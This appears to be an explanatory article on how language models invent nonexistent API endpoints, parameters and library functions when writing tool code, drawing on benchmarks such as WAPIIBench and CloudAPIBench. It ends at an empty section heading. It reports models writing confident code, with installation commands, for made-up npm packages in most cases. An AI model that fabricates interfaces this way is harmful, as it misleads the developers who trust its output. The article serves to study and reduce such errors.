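# Invented API calls in tool code written by language models, and how they are detected

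## What code must get right to call an external API

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations that a library or online service offers to other programs, with the names and inputs that each operation accepts. Google Calendar's API, for example, has a few dozen operations, such as creating a calendar, moving an event and listing who has access. A program that uses the API has to reproduce its names exactly. Software that looks for a field called "summary" will not find it under "name", even if a person could work out what was meant.

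Language models now write much of the code that calls external APIs, and some of that code refers to operations or inputs that the APIs do not have. Research papers usually call this API hallucination; a plainer term is an invented call. The code around an invented call can have correct syntax and sensible names, so a reader who does not know the API cannot spot the mistake.

### Writing a tool and calling one

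A tool is a function that an AI agent (a language model that acts through other software) can call to get something done outside its own text. Here is a small one in Python that creates a calendar in a user's Google account:

```python
def create_calendar(title, time_zone):
    response = requests.post(
        CALENDAR_API + "/calendars",
        headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + TOKEN},
        json={"summary": title, "timeZone": time_zone},
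    )
    return response.json()
```

`requests` is a Python library for sending web requests. `CALENDAR_API` stands for the address of Google's calendar service, and `TOKEN` for the user's credential.

An agent can use the finished tool without seeing this code, because it works from a description of the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the description includes the tool's name, some text about what it does and a schema of the expected parameters (Model Context Protocol documentation). To use the tool, the agent sends a short message to an MCP server, the program that receives the message and runs the function. An example in the official MCP blog's announcement of the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, "otters". For the function above, the message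 would contain the name `create_calendar`, a title and a time zone.

Agents make mistakes at this stage, such as picking the wrong tool or filling in the wrong title. The model that writes the tool needs to know details the agent never deals with. It must know that the request goes to a path ending in `/calendars`, that Google's field for a calendar's title is `summary`, and that `timeZone` is one word with a capital Z. If the model writes `name` instead of `summary`, every agent that later uses the tool will send the wrong field name, even if it fills in the title correctly.

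*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compares a real API operation with the tool that wraps it. GitHub's API operation for searching code repositories takes the search text in a parameter called `q`. GitHub's official MCP server offers agents the same search as a tool, `search_repositories`, where that parameter is called `query`, though `sort` and `order` keep their names. Code between the agent and GitHub has to turn `query` into `q`, so whoever writes that code must know both interfaces.

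### The parts of a request

When `create_calendar` runs, it sends a message over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. The message looks roughly like this:

```
POST /calendar/v3/calendars HTTP/1.1
Host: www.googleapis.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"summary": "Example Calendar", "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"}
```

`POST` is the method, which indicates the kind of action. GET reads something, POST typically creates it, PUT and PATCH change it, and DELETE removes it. The path follows the method and includes the API's version number. The next line gives the server's address, which together with the path makes up the URL. The lines from `Host` to `Content-Type` are headers, which hold information about the request, including the credential and the format of the body. The body is the data below the blank line, which here consists of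 two JSON fields.

Inputs can also go in the URL's path or in its query parameters. To read one calendar's details, for example, a program sends GET to `/calendars/` followed by that calendar's identifier. Query parameters come after a question mark at the end of the URL, as in `?q=otters&sort=stars` for the GitHub search. So an input can have the right name and value and still be in the wrong place.

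The code must also authenticate, because a request that is correct in every other respect can still lack permission. Google requires an access token that covers at least one of three scopes, which are named permissions that the user has granted. A token that only allows reading calendars is not enough to create one. Other services require a fixed key, or a key and a secret, and the code has to put them in the part of the request that the service requires.

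*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) uses "endpoint" to mean the combination of a method and a URL. It introduces WAPIIBench, which tests whether models can write web requests for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The paper gives three reasons why these requests are harder to write than ordinary function calls. The code has to identify the operation by a method and a long URL instead of one short function name. It has to supply several lists of arguments instead of one, often with nested structures. And the documentation is outside the codebase, so a model that reads the surrounding files will not find it there.

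### SDKs and specifications

Many services also publish a software development kit, or SDK, a library that wraps the web API in ordinary functions. In Google's Python library, creating a calendar looks like this:

```python
calendar = {"summary": "Example Calendar", "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"}
service.calendars().insert(body=calendar).execute()
```

The library handles the path and the method, but the programmer or model has to know the library's own names. The function is `insert`, so a model that guesses `create` has invented a function. The names also vary by language. Google's Ruby library has `insert_calendar`, with the time zone as `time_zone`, while the Java library has a separate function for each field, such as `setSummary`. A programmer or model that knows the web API well can therefore still get the SDK wrong.

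A web API's specification, a machine-readable description of its endpoints and parameters, determines whether a name exists. Most specifications use the OpenAPI format. Google has its own format, Discovery, with much the same content. For example, Google's entry for looking up one calendar in a user's list gives the path, the method (GET) and one parameter, `calendarId`, a required string that belongs in the path. A program can use entries like this to check a request or generate the code for it.

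A model may write tool code from memory, or it may have the API's specification or other documentation in its prompt. Results from one of these tasks do not carry over to the other. Including the full specification is not always practical. Slack's has more than 20,000 lines, or about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which Maninger and colleagues note was more than most of the models they evaluated could take in at once.

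### One correct call and several faulty ones

The calendar request is a convenient example because Google documents it fully and a very similar request does something else. The task is to create a secondary calendar, one in addition to the account's primary calendar. The correct call is a POST to `/calendar/v3/calendars` with a required "summary" and an optional "timeZone". In the table below, every row after the first is a constructed illustration, not model output. Its paths are relative to `/calendar/v3`.

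| Request | Inputs | Compared with Google's documentation | Kind of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST `/calendars` | summary, timeZone | Creates a secondary calendar | Correct |
| POST `/users/me/calendars` | summary, timeZone | No such path | Invented endpoint |
| POST `/calendars` | name, timeZone | A calendar has no field "name", and "summary" is missing | Invented parameter |
| PUT `/calendars` | summary, timeZone | The path exists, but only with POST | Invented endpoint (wrong method) |
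| POST `/calendars` | timeZone | The required "summary" is missing | Illegal, with nothing invented |
| POST `/users/me/calendarList` | id of an existing calendar | Adds that calendar to the user's list | Legal but wrong |
| POST `/calendars` | summary, timeZone, userIp | "userIp" is deprecated in favour of "quotaUser" | Outdated |

An **invented call** is a call to a function, endpoint or parameter that is absent from the version of the API it targets. Google's list of endpoints does not include the path `/users/me/calendars`, although it is a reasonable guess because other paths in the API begin with `/users/me/`. PUT `/calendars` is also invented, even though the method and the path both exist. The list gives `/calendars` only the POST method, and PUT updates an existing calendar at the longer path that ends in the calendar's identifier. Using "name" for a calendar's title is a similar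 error. Google's *Calendars* page lists the title as "summary" and uses "name" only in the settings for event labels.

An **illegal call** is any call that violates the specification. If the specification is complete, every invented call to a web API is also illegal. But some illegal calls are not invented, such as the request that leaves out "summary", which uses only real names. Distinguishing the two helps in finding the cause, since a forgotten field may need a different remedy from a made-up one.

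A **legal but wrong call** is one that the specification permits but that does not do what the task asked. In Google's API, a user's calendar list holds the calendars that appear in that user's interface, along with personal settings such as colours. A POST to the list adds a calendar that already exists. Google calls this operation "insert", the same name it uses for creating a calendar, so the two are easy to confuse. To be legal, the call must send an "id", which Google's *CalendarList* page marks as required. If a model picked this endpoint but kept the original "summary" and "timeZone", the call would be illegal, because the "id" would be missing and Google lists the other two fields as read-only. The same confusion can therefore produce a legal or an illegal call, depending on which fields the model sends.

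An **outdated call** was correct for an earlier version of an API, but the current version has removed it or is phasing it out. For example, a copy of Google's Discovery file lists the "userIp" parameter as deprecated and directs programmers to "quotaUser". A call that uses "userIp" is valid as long as the entry remains. After the entry is removed, the same call uses a parameter that doesn't exist, and the code alone doesn't show whether that parameter is outdated or invented. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the opening exchange between client and server but only deprecated three other features, which, according to its announcement, will work for at least another twelve months.

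Papers draw these distinctions differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Maninger and colleagues check each part of a request separately, first against the expected answer for correctness and then against the specification for legality. Under their scheme, PUT `/calendars` has a correct URL and an illegal method, so it would not count as an illegal URL even though the endpoint does not exist. The calendar-list request has a legal but incorrect URL.

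In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define hallucination much more broadly. Their categories include a function that does not exist in NumPy, a real function that the installed version of PyTorch is too old to have, and a program that sorts a list by a different method from the one the user requested. The last example is legal but wrong, and Maninger and colleagues would not count its equivalent as a violation. Gao and colleagues also tie hallucination to a model's overconfidence under uncertainty. They concede that hallucinations remain difficult to tell apart from ordinary mistakes, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so from the code alone. A definition based on the specification is more practical in this respect, because anyone with the right version of the file can apply it without a theory of what happened inside the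 model.

### What official MCP servers are made of

All this matters for tools because they rely heavily on outside services, as Mastouri and colleagues found in a census of official MCP servers, the ones listed in a catalogue that the AI company Anthropic maintains. Two of the researchers independently inspected each server's code, following every tool from its entry point to its first contact with an outside service. Of the 114 servers they could analyse, 88.6% used the vendor's REST API, 87 of them for every tool and 14 for only some. (REST is the prevailing style of web API, in which URLs identify things such as calendars and HTTP methods act on them.) Most of the other servers connected to databases directly or used other kinds of interface.

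That percentage is probably too high for official servers in general, because the researchers excluded servers whose vendors have no publicly documented REST API. That step removed about two in five of the repositories with working code. They then dropped projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

The selection matters less for the findings about the 87 fully REST-backed servers. In 80 of them, or 92%, every tool was a bare wrapper, meaning that it turned its parameters into a request, sent the request and returned the response, with at most routine handling of credentials, formatting, paging and errors. The `create_calendar` function above is one. The other seven servers called the same REST APIs, though some of their tools combined several calls or passed results through a second model. A bare wrapper contains little besides the request, so it is of little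 use if the request is wrong.

The 80 servers had 2,436 tools between them, and the census records how each one reached its service:

| How the tool reaches the service | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP request written directly in the code | 1,579 | 64.8% |
| SDK | 705 | 28.9% |
| Client generated from an OpenAPI specification | 111 | 4.6% |
| Command-line program | 41 | 1.7% |

These figures describe how tools work, regardless of who or what wrote them, but they also indicate what a model has to produce when it writes a typical one. Nearly two-thirds of the tools call the service without an SDK, so whoever writes the request has to supply the method, the path and the field names. In `create_calendar`, the path and field names are plain strings, and Python accepts either "summary" or "name" as a field name.

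## How often models invent endpoints and parameters from memory

Measuring how often a model gets paths and field names wrong requires comparing the requests it writes without documentation against correct requests for the same tasks, across many tasks. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* provides a test set for this, WAPIIBench, which covers four services. Its creators knew of no earlier dataset for requests that a model writes directly, without an SDK.

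All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates below are historical. The results still show which parts of a request models get wrong and how errors in those parts combine.

### The tasks

WAPIIBench has 395 tasks, one for every endpoint in the four APIs: 174 for Slack, 167 for the project-management service Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. Each task pairs a plain-English description with the request that carries it out, split into a method, a URL and arguments (the names and values a call supplies for an endpoint's parameters). One task is to create a secondary calendar, and another is to save a specific Asana project as a template with a given name and make it public to the team.

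The researchers first looked for tasks in public code on GitHub, but comments in real code rarely explain exactly what a request should do, and the code would not have covered every endpoint. So they instead gave the full specifications to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could read two million tokens at once, and had it write the task descriptions and the requests. A program compared each request with the specification and found 9 that did not fit, which the researchers corrected. They then read all 395 tasks to check that each was solvable, that its request solved it, and that the description and the request contained the same arguments. They found and fixed problems in 58 tasks, about one in seven.

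The tested models received far less information. The prompt named the API, described the task and gave general instructions, such as to include every parameter the task needs and no others, but it contained no documentation. The model then had to continue a short piece of JavaScript that uses Axios, a popular library for sending web requests.

There were two versions of this exercise. In **full completion**, the code stops just after the library's name, so the model has to supply the method, the URL and the arguments:

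```javascript
// Create a secondary calendar called "Example Calendar" (Los Angeles time).
axios.
```

In **argument completion**, the correct method and URL are already there, and the model writes only the arguments:

```javascript
axios.post('https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/calendars',
```

The second version resembles autocomplete in a code editor, which finishes a line the programmer has started. Each model attempted each task once, always taking the most probable next token, so a repeat run should give the same answer. The benchmark then ran the code, intercepted the request before it left the machine and compared it with the expected one.

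### What the benchmark counts

| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
| Correct calls | The method, the URL and all the arguments match the expected request |
| Correct URLs | The URL is the expected one |
| Illegal URLs | The specification has no such URL |
| Correct methods | The method is the expected one |
| Illegal methods | The specification does not define this method for this URL |
| Argument precision | Of the arguments the model wrote, the share that belong in the request |
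| Argument recall | Of the arguments the request needed, the share the model wrote |
| Value accuracy | Where an argument's name is right, how often its value is right too |
| Illegal arguments | The share of written arguments that the endpoint does not accept |
| Illegal calls | The share of calls that violate the specification at least once |

The last two apply only to argument completion. Suppose a calendar request needs "summary" and "timeZone", and the model writes "timeZone" and "name". Precision and recall are then both one half, and one of the two arguments, "name", is illegal.

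Some URLs are legal but wrong, so the correct and illegal shares do not add up to 100%. In full completion, 78% of GPT-4o's URLs were correct and 9% were illegal. The other 13% were real URLs that did not fit the task, so a check against the specification alone would not have detected the errors.

Most of these measures are calculated both over all 395 tasks and over only the tasks where the code ran. The difference matters because the benchmark can't inspect a request that the code never sends. In full completion, only 57% of DeepSeek-Coder 7B's code ran. Its rate of illegal URLs was 10% over all tasks, almost as low as GPT-4o's, but 17% over the code that ran. Its rate of correct URLs was 35% over all tasks and 62% over the code that ran. The rate over code that ran is better for estimating what a model has learned about an API, and the rate over all tasks is better for estimating how often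 a user gets something that works.

### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

The paper covers 21 open models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The table shows some of them. The shares of correct calls are out of all 395 tasks, and the illegal shares are out of the code that ran.

| Model | Correct calls, full completion | Illegal URLs, full completion | Correct calls, endpoint supplied | Illegal arguments, endpoint supplied |
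|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ 16B | 6% | 39% | 12% | 25% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 26% | 22% | 25% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 17% | 14% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0% | no runnable code | 38% | 11% |
| Code Llama 7B | 12% | 28% | 23% | 6% |
| Code Llama 70B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | no runnable code | 29% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 23% | 63% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 9% | 77% | 5% |

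In full completion, between 14% and 39% of URLs were illegal among the open models that produced runnable code. In argument completion, where the endpoint was supplied, between 6% and 31% of the open models' arguments were illegal. For GPT-4o, 9% of URLs and 5% of arguments were illegal. GPT-4o solved 60% of the tasks in full completion and 77% in argument completion, while no open model solved more than 30% in the first or 40% in the second.

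Part of that gap may reflect how well the models follow instructions rather than how well they know APIs. The open models were all base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. GPT-4o is a chat model, so it had an advantage with a prompt full of instructions. The researchers chose base models because chat models tend to add remarks or rewrite the starter code, which makes their answers hard to process automatically.

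Some of the better scores may also overstate how well the models know the APIs. Code Llama 7B had the lowest share of illegal arguments of any open model, but it left out 52% of the arguments it should have written, which gave it fewer chances to invent one, and it solved only 23% of the tasks. Most open models chose the right HTTP method more than 80% of the time, but 355 of the 395 tasks use either GET or POST, so the choice was usually between two methods. Most endpoints require an Authorization header, which is easy to predict and raises the precision figures.

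The results also varied by service. When given the endpoint, StarCoder2 15B made illegal calls in 8% of the Google Calendar tasks and 55% of the Slack tasks. GPT-4o invented no URLs for the two Google services, compared with 12% for Asana and 10% for Slack. The researchers suspect the rates differ because models were trained on more code for some APIs than for others.

In full completion, GPT-4o solved 89% of the 37 Google Calendar tasks. Every URL and argument was correct. In the about four tasks it failed, it used the wrong HTTP method, but one that the specification allows for that URL. Google Calendar is the only one of the four APIs with PATCH endpoints, and it has exactly four, so GPT-4o most likely used PUT to update something when the task called for PATCH. If so, it invented nothing, and a check against the specification would have passed all 37 requests.

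Gemini 1.5 Pro is a rare case of a model observed both with and without documentation. With the specifications in its prompt, it wrote 395 requests, of which only 9 failed the automatic check. When the researchers later ran it through the benchmark without the specifications, like the other models, 20% of its URLs were illegal and it solved 45% of the tasks. They left this result out of their comparison because a model may have an unfair advantage on tasks it wrote itself. Any such advantage would have improved its benchmark results, so the gap might otherwise have been wider. The two exercises also differ in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

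At a 9% rate of illegal URLs, a server with many tools would probably have at least one that doesn't work. The 80 servers of bare wrappers in the census by Mastouri and colleagues had about 30 tools each. If a model wrote 30 requests from memory and each URL had a 9% chance of not existing, two or three tools would fail on average, and the chance that all 30 URLs exist would be about 6%.

### How small errors spoil a whole call

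Code Llama 70B, the best of the open models, got most of the individual parts right and most of the calls wrong. In full completion, 72% of its runnable code had the right URL and 89% had the right method. If these two parts failed independently, 64% of calls would have both right. The average call contained 69% of the arguments it needed, and where the name was right, the value was right 84% of the time. Multiplying the four numbers gives

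0.72 × 0.89 × 0.69 × 0.84 ≈ 0.37.

A correct call must also contain nothing extra, and on average a quarter of the arguments in a call did not belong. The measured score was 31%.

The multiplication gives only a rough estimate. A model that picks the wrong URL will often get the arguments wrong too, and this overlap raises the true score above the product. But a task with four arguments needs all four to be right, which is harder than an average recall of 69% suggests. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the closeness of 37% to 31% is partly luck.

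Counting invented parameters per argument understates the problem for someone who needs the whole request to work. With the endpoint supplied, 9% of Code Llama 70B's arguments were illegal, but 23% of its calls violated the specification at least once. We would expect about that rate from calls with three arguments each, since 1 − 0.91³ is 25%. For StarCoder2 15B, 14% of arguments and 36% of calls were illegal.

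Invention still accounted for less than half of the failures. Code Llama 70B failed 60% of the argument completion tasks. It made illegal calls in 23% of the tasks, and in another 37% it broke no rule that the benchmark checks but left out an argument, gave a wrong value or added something the task did not ask for. GPT-4o failed 23% of the tasks, including 9% with illegal calls. For both models, even a perfect check against the specification would have caught only about four in ten failures.

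### Scores of zero

Eight of the open models, all six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and both sizes of Llama 3.1, scored 0% in full completion. Almost none of their code ran, so these scores do not show that the models lacked all knowledge of the APIs. Qwen2.5-Coder mostly did not continue the starter code. Llama 3.1 skipped the method, so what followed `axios.` was not valid JavaScript. The researchers thought a different prompt might have fixed this, but they wanted to use the same one for every model.

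The argument completion results suggest that the proposed cause is correct. When the method and URL were already in place, the same models' code ran about as often as the other models' code, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 38% of the tasks, almost as many as the best open model.

The paper's tables also list these models as having 0% illegal URLs, but that is because there were no requests to inspect. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B produced runnable code for only three of 395 tasks. Two of the three URLs were correct, so its share of correct URLs among runnable code is 67%, higher than StarCoder2's.

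### What the benchmark leaves out

Asana, Slack and the two Google services are popular and well documented, and a model has probably seen a good deal of code for them. Results for a small company's API could be much worse. All the code is JavaScript with Axios, so the benchmark leaves out other languages as well as SDKs. (CloudAPIBench, a separate benchmark, covers calls through the SDKs of cloud services.)

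WAPIIBench also checks only the outgoing request. A tool usually has to handle the reply, if only to pass it on or report an error, and its code can just as easily look for a field that the reply doesn't contain. Such a mistake doesn't affect a model's score.

The researchers found and fixed several errors in the specifications themselves, and had to add instructions for Slack because its API had changed in ways that the file did not reflect. Some rules also appear only in text meant for human readers. Google Calendar, for instance, limits a page of results to 250 entries, but its specification states this only in the description of the `maxResults` parameter. An automatic check does not use that description, so it would accept a request for 500 entries.

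The tasks could be easier or harder than ordinary work. They use few optional parameters and often have placeholder values, which should make them easier. But each endpoint has one task, so a rarely used operation counts as much as posting a message to a Slack channel.

### The follow-up and the code from GitHub

In July 2026, largely the same team published a follow-up, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026). They mainly tested two remedies, documentation in the prompt and constrained decoding, but also measured how models performed without either. They used 24 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, again all from 2024 or earlier. They reported a single rate for invented endpoints, including misspelled ones, whereas the first paper gave separate rates for illegal URLs and illegal methods.

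A second dataset came from real code. A search of GitHub found 277 JavaScript files that use Axios. Most were unsuitable, for example because they didn't show the server's address or called an API that has no OpenAPI specification. The 18 remaining files yielded 28 tasks for 11 APIs, including GitHub, YouTube, Telegram and the cryptocurrency service Etherscan. Each task gave the model the original file up to the request, minus anything that would give the answer away, such as a similar call to the same API.

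The averages below are for the open models that produced at least some runnable code, and are out of all tasks.

| | 395 original tasks | 28 tasks from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, full completion | 13% | 47% |
| Invented endpoints, full completion | 31% | 29% |
| Correct calls, endpoint supplied | 26% | 55% |
| Calls with an invented parameter, endpoint supplied | 39% | 20% |

The models solved far more of the tasks from GitHub. Maninger and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being common uses of well-known APIs, which were likely in the models' training data. Several of these tasks also need no arguments beyond those in the path, so a model given the endpoint only has to close the parenthesis.

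The rate of invented endpoints barely changed, though, and it should have fallen too if familiarity were the whole explanation. Simpler arguments may explain much of the difference, but 28 tasks are too few to tell. Each task is worth 3.6 percentage points, so Code Llama 70B's lead over GPT-4o in full completion on this dataset, 71% to 64%, is a difference of two tasks (20 against 18).

On the original tasks, calls with an invented parameter (39%) were more common than invented endpoints (31%). The researchers argue that a model free to choose an endpoint can pick one it knows, even if it is the wrong one, while a model given an endpoint has to supply parameters whether or not it knows them. This seems plausible, and if it is right, full completion hides some of what a model doesn't know, because the model can use a wrong endpoint it knows instead of inventing one.

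The follow-up also gives reason not to rely heavily on any single score. It used the same 395 tasks, and the researchers describe the differences from their earlier results as small and due to minor changes in the prompt and the software. That is a fair description of the averages, but some models' scores changed considerably. In argument completion, GPT-4o's score fell from 77% to 59%, below that of GPT-4o mini, and its share of illegal arguments rose from 5% to 15%. Code Llama 7B fell from 23% to 5%, while Code Llama 13B rose from 12% to 26%. The new prompt told models to prefer one type of authentication and always use HTTPS, among other small edits, but the researchers do not explain why some models were so sensitive to the changes. GPT-4o's full-completion score hardly changed, at 58%, with 15% invented endpoints.

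### Newer models

No published measurement of how often the frontier models of 2026 invent web endpoints has turned up. The closest substitute, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), concerns software libraries. It put 200 difficult coding questions, each with two follow-ups, to models that were current at the start of the year. One question asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that implement a certain method of keeping a cluster of computers synchronized. A second model with web search then checked each response for packages, imports, functions or arguments that do not exist.

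Without web search, 26% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.5 contained at least one invented call, as did 32% of those from Gemini 3 Pro and 32% of those from GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. These figures are not comparable with the WAPIIBench ones, because the test questions are deliberately obscure and the rate is measured per response rather than per call. If a response contains ten library calls and each has a 3% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 26%. The direction of change is more informative. Without reasoning mode, the rate was 50% for GPT-5 and 37% for GPT-5.2, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company. Invented endpoints have probably also become rarer since GPT-4o, but the size of the decline is unknown.

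Models seem to invent much less when the request is ordinary. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 91 programming tasks that have a solution. Across all the models, 5% of responses contained something made up, and the rates for the five models from 2026 ranged from 0% to 9%. The model at 9%, MiniMax-M3, called two methods that do not exist in Java's standard library.

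These 91 tasks were the control group for the main experiment, which used 270 requests that no one could fulfil as written, many of them because they named something that does not exist. When asked for a made-up package from npm, the public JavaScript package registry, even the five largest models wrote code for it 87% of the time, often with installation commands and lists of options. Misspelled names were much less dangerous, since 86% of responses across all models handled them properly.

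The wording of the request also mattered. Dasu and colleagues found that models wrote baseless code for 64% of impossible requests for an example for internal documentation, and 43% of those from someone learning the language. They did not test web endpoints, but if models respond the same way to requests involving them, a developer who misremembers an endpoint and asks for a tool that wraps it will probably get that tool.

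## Why rare and changed interfaces are invented most often

Many explanations of invented calls come from people who read faulty code and judged what went wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for six models in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* and named four possible factors, including poor training data and a limited capacity to acquire knowledge. These factors are plausible, but finished code seldom shows which one caused an error. Controlled tests give firmer evidence, which points to names the model has rarely seen and interfaces that have changed. Training may also reward guessing over admitting ignorance, though the argument for this is mostly theoretical.

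### How a model arrives at a name

A language model writes a function name in pieces. For each piece it computes, from the text so far, how probable every possible continuation is. Nothing in this process checks the finished name against a list of real ones. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, give an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Google's CodeGemma 7B had to continue this Python code:

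```python
# Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment
response = client.
```

The right function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. CodeGemma wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist, and gave it three arguments.

The model probably starts with `get_` because the comment begins with "Get" and a great many function names begin that way. It then likely builds the rest of the name from the comment's next words, "latest upgrade details", since function names usually restate what the function does. A model that had seen the real name in hundreds of programs would probably follow `get_` with `compose`, but the real name appears at most ten times in the large public collection of code that Jain and colleagues searched. With so few examples, the general naming pattern likely outweighs the specific name. The model then probably fills in the arguments the same way.

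Following the pattern often gives the right answer. Another rare Azure function, `send_dtmf_tones`, has the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call", so a model could get the name right without ever having seen it. Following the pattern leads to errors when the provider chose less obvious words.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a limit for facts that follow no pattern at all, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The proof treats the model as a judge of possible answers. Take a half-and-half mix of valid statements and randomly chosen false ones, and sort them by whether the model gives each a probability above a certain threshold. Then

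error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is normally small at this stage. If the model had no chance to learn a fact, the sorting is no better than a coin toss and the first term is 1. Plausible false answers also far outnumber valid ones, so the error rate must be close to 100%.

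The proof shows why errors should concentrate on API names that have few examples in the training data and follow no obvious pattern, even if the data contain no mistakes. It does not give a rate for invented calls, because API names are more regular than birthdays.

### Rare functions in CloudAPIBench

Jain and colleagues tested this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one function from the SDKs of Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each task contains the imports, a ready-made client object and a comment describing what to do, and stops just before the call to that function.

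To estimate how familiar each function was to the models, the researchers searched The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. In the files that concern AWS or Azure, they counted every call to, or definition of, a function with the same name. Functions with up to 10 occurrences count as rare, those with 11 to 100 as medium and the others as common. The researchers acknowledge that the counts contain some noise. The counts are also only a proxy for what most of the models saw in training, although StarCoder2 did train on The Stack v2.

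A program judged each call by creating a dummy function with the real function's name and parameters, then checking whether Python would accept the model's call. This tests the call's form but not whether its values make sense. A call to a different real function counts as a failure, so the failures include some valid calls to the wrong function.

These are the shares of valid calls for some of the 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier:

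| Model | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 88% | 53% | 12% |
| Granite-Code 20B | 88% | 69% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

Every model did much worse on rare functions, and general programming skill helped little. GPT-4o scored 90% on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 52%, but they were less than four points apart on rare functions.

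GPT-4o scored 38.58% on rare functions, passing 103 of 267 tasks. Of its 164 failures, 87 were calls to functions that do not exist, 55 used the right function with missing or unacceptable arguments, and 22 used a real function that did not fit the task. It therefore invented a function in about a third of the rare tasks. Invented functions also made up more than half of the failures for the largest model in each of the other four families.

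Models also invented arguments for common functions. CodeGemma, for example, gave the AWS function `complete_lifecycle_action` an argument called `LifecycleHookToken`. The real parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`, and the call also needs a `LifecycleHookName`, so the model seems to have blended the two names.

The link with frequency is a correlation, since Jain and colleagues could not change how often a model had seen a function. They spread the number of required arguments evenly within each frequency band, so rare functions should not be harder just because they need more arguments. But rare functions may also be newer or have odder names. Maninger and colleagues suspected that unequal training data also explained the differences between services in WAPIIBench, though they did not count training examples.

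Frequency does not predict invention in every field. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which examines how models assign standard numerical codes to medical terms, reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a concept appears in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invent a code for it. This is probably because the summaries describe conditions in words, so a condition can be common in them while its code is rare in the training data. If so, invention depends on how often the exact name or code appears in the training data, where even a popular service can have rare endpoints.

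### Supplying the missing documentation

Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on the cause. They gave StarCoder2 3B the documentation for exactly the right function and changed nothing else. Over all 622 tasks, its share of valid calls was:

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 42% |
| Function name | 36 | 53% |
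| Name and description | 79 | 53% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 87% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 89% |

Giving the model a short list of arguments prevented about three-quarters of the failures, so most of them happened because the model lacked information it could have used. Giving it only the name helped far less, which suggests that the model often did not know the arguments either.

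In practice, a program has to find the right documentation before the model can use it. The researchers had the model write a first attempt, used that as a search query, added the best match to the prompt and let the model try again. They set the search to return the right function's documentation only half the time. Using this method for every task raised GPT-4o's score on rare functions from 38.58% to 47.94% but lowered its score on common ones by 39.02 points.

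| GPT-4o | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Documentation for every task | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

In the second row, all three scores are close to 50%, the rate at which the search found the right page. GPT-4o seems to have mostly followed the page it was given, even for functions it could call correctly without help. StarCoder2 3B was also sensitive to bad pages. Documentation hurt its results on common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

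For the last row, the researchers used two signals to decide when to search the documentation. One was an index of all the real functions. If the function name in the model's first attempt was not in the index, the model had invented it, so they searched. This check alone missed real functions that did not fit the task and wrong arguments to the right function. With StarCoder2 3B, it prevented a drop in the score on common functions, but the score on rare ones was 36%, compared with 46% when the model was given documentation for every task.

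The other signal was the model's confidence, measured as the lowest probability of any token in the function's name. One wrong token can make the whole name invalid, and an average could hide a bad guess among several obvious tokens. Across several models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid. The combined method searched whenever the name was missing from the index or the confidence was below 0.8. With GPT-4o, it searched in 3% of the common tasks and 51% of the rare ones.

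The combined method also beat constant searching on rare functions, by 55% to 48%, probably because it left more of GPT-4o's correct first attempts unchanged. But it lowered DeepSeek-Coder 33B's score on common functions from 90% to 87%.

### Interfaces that have changed

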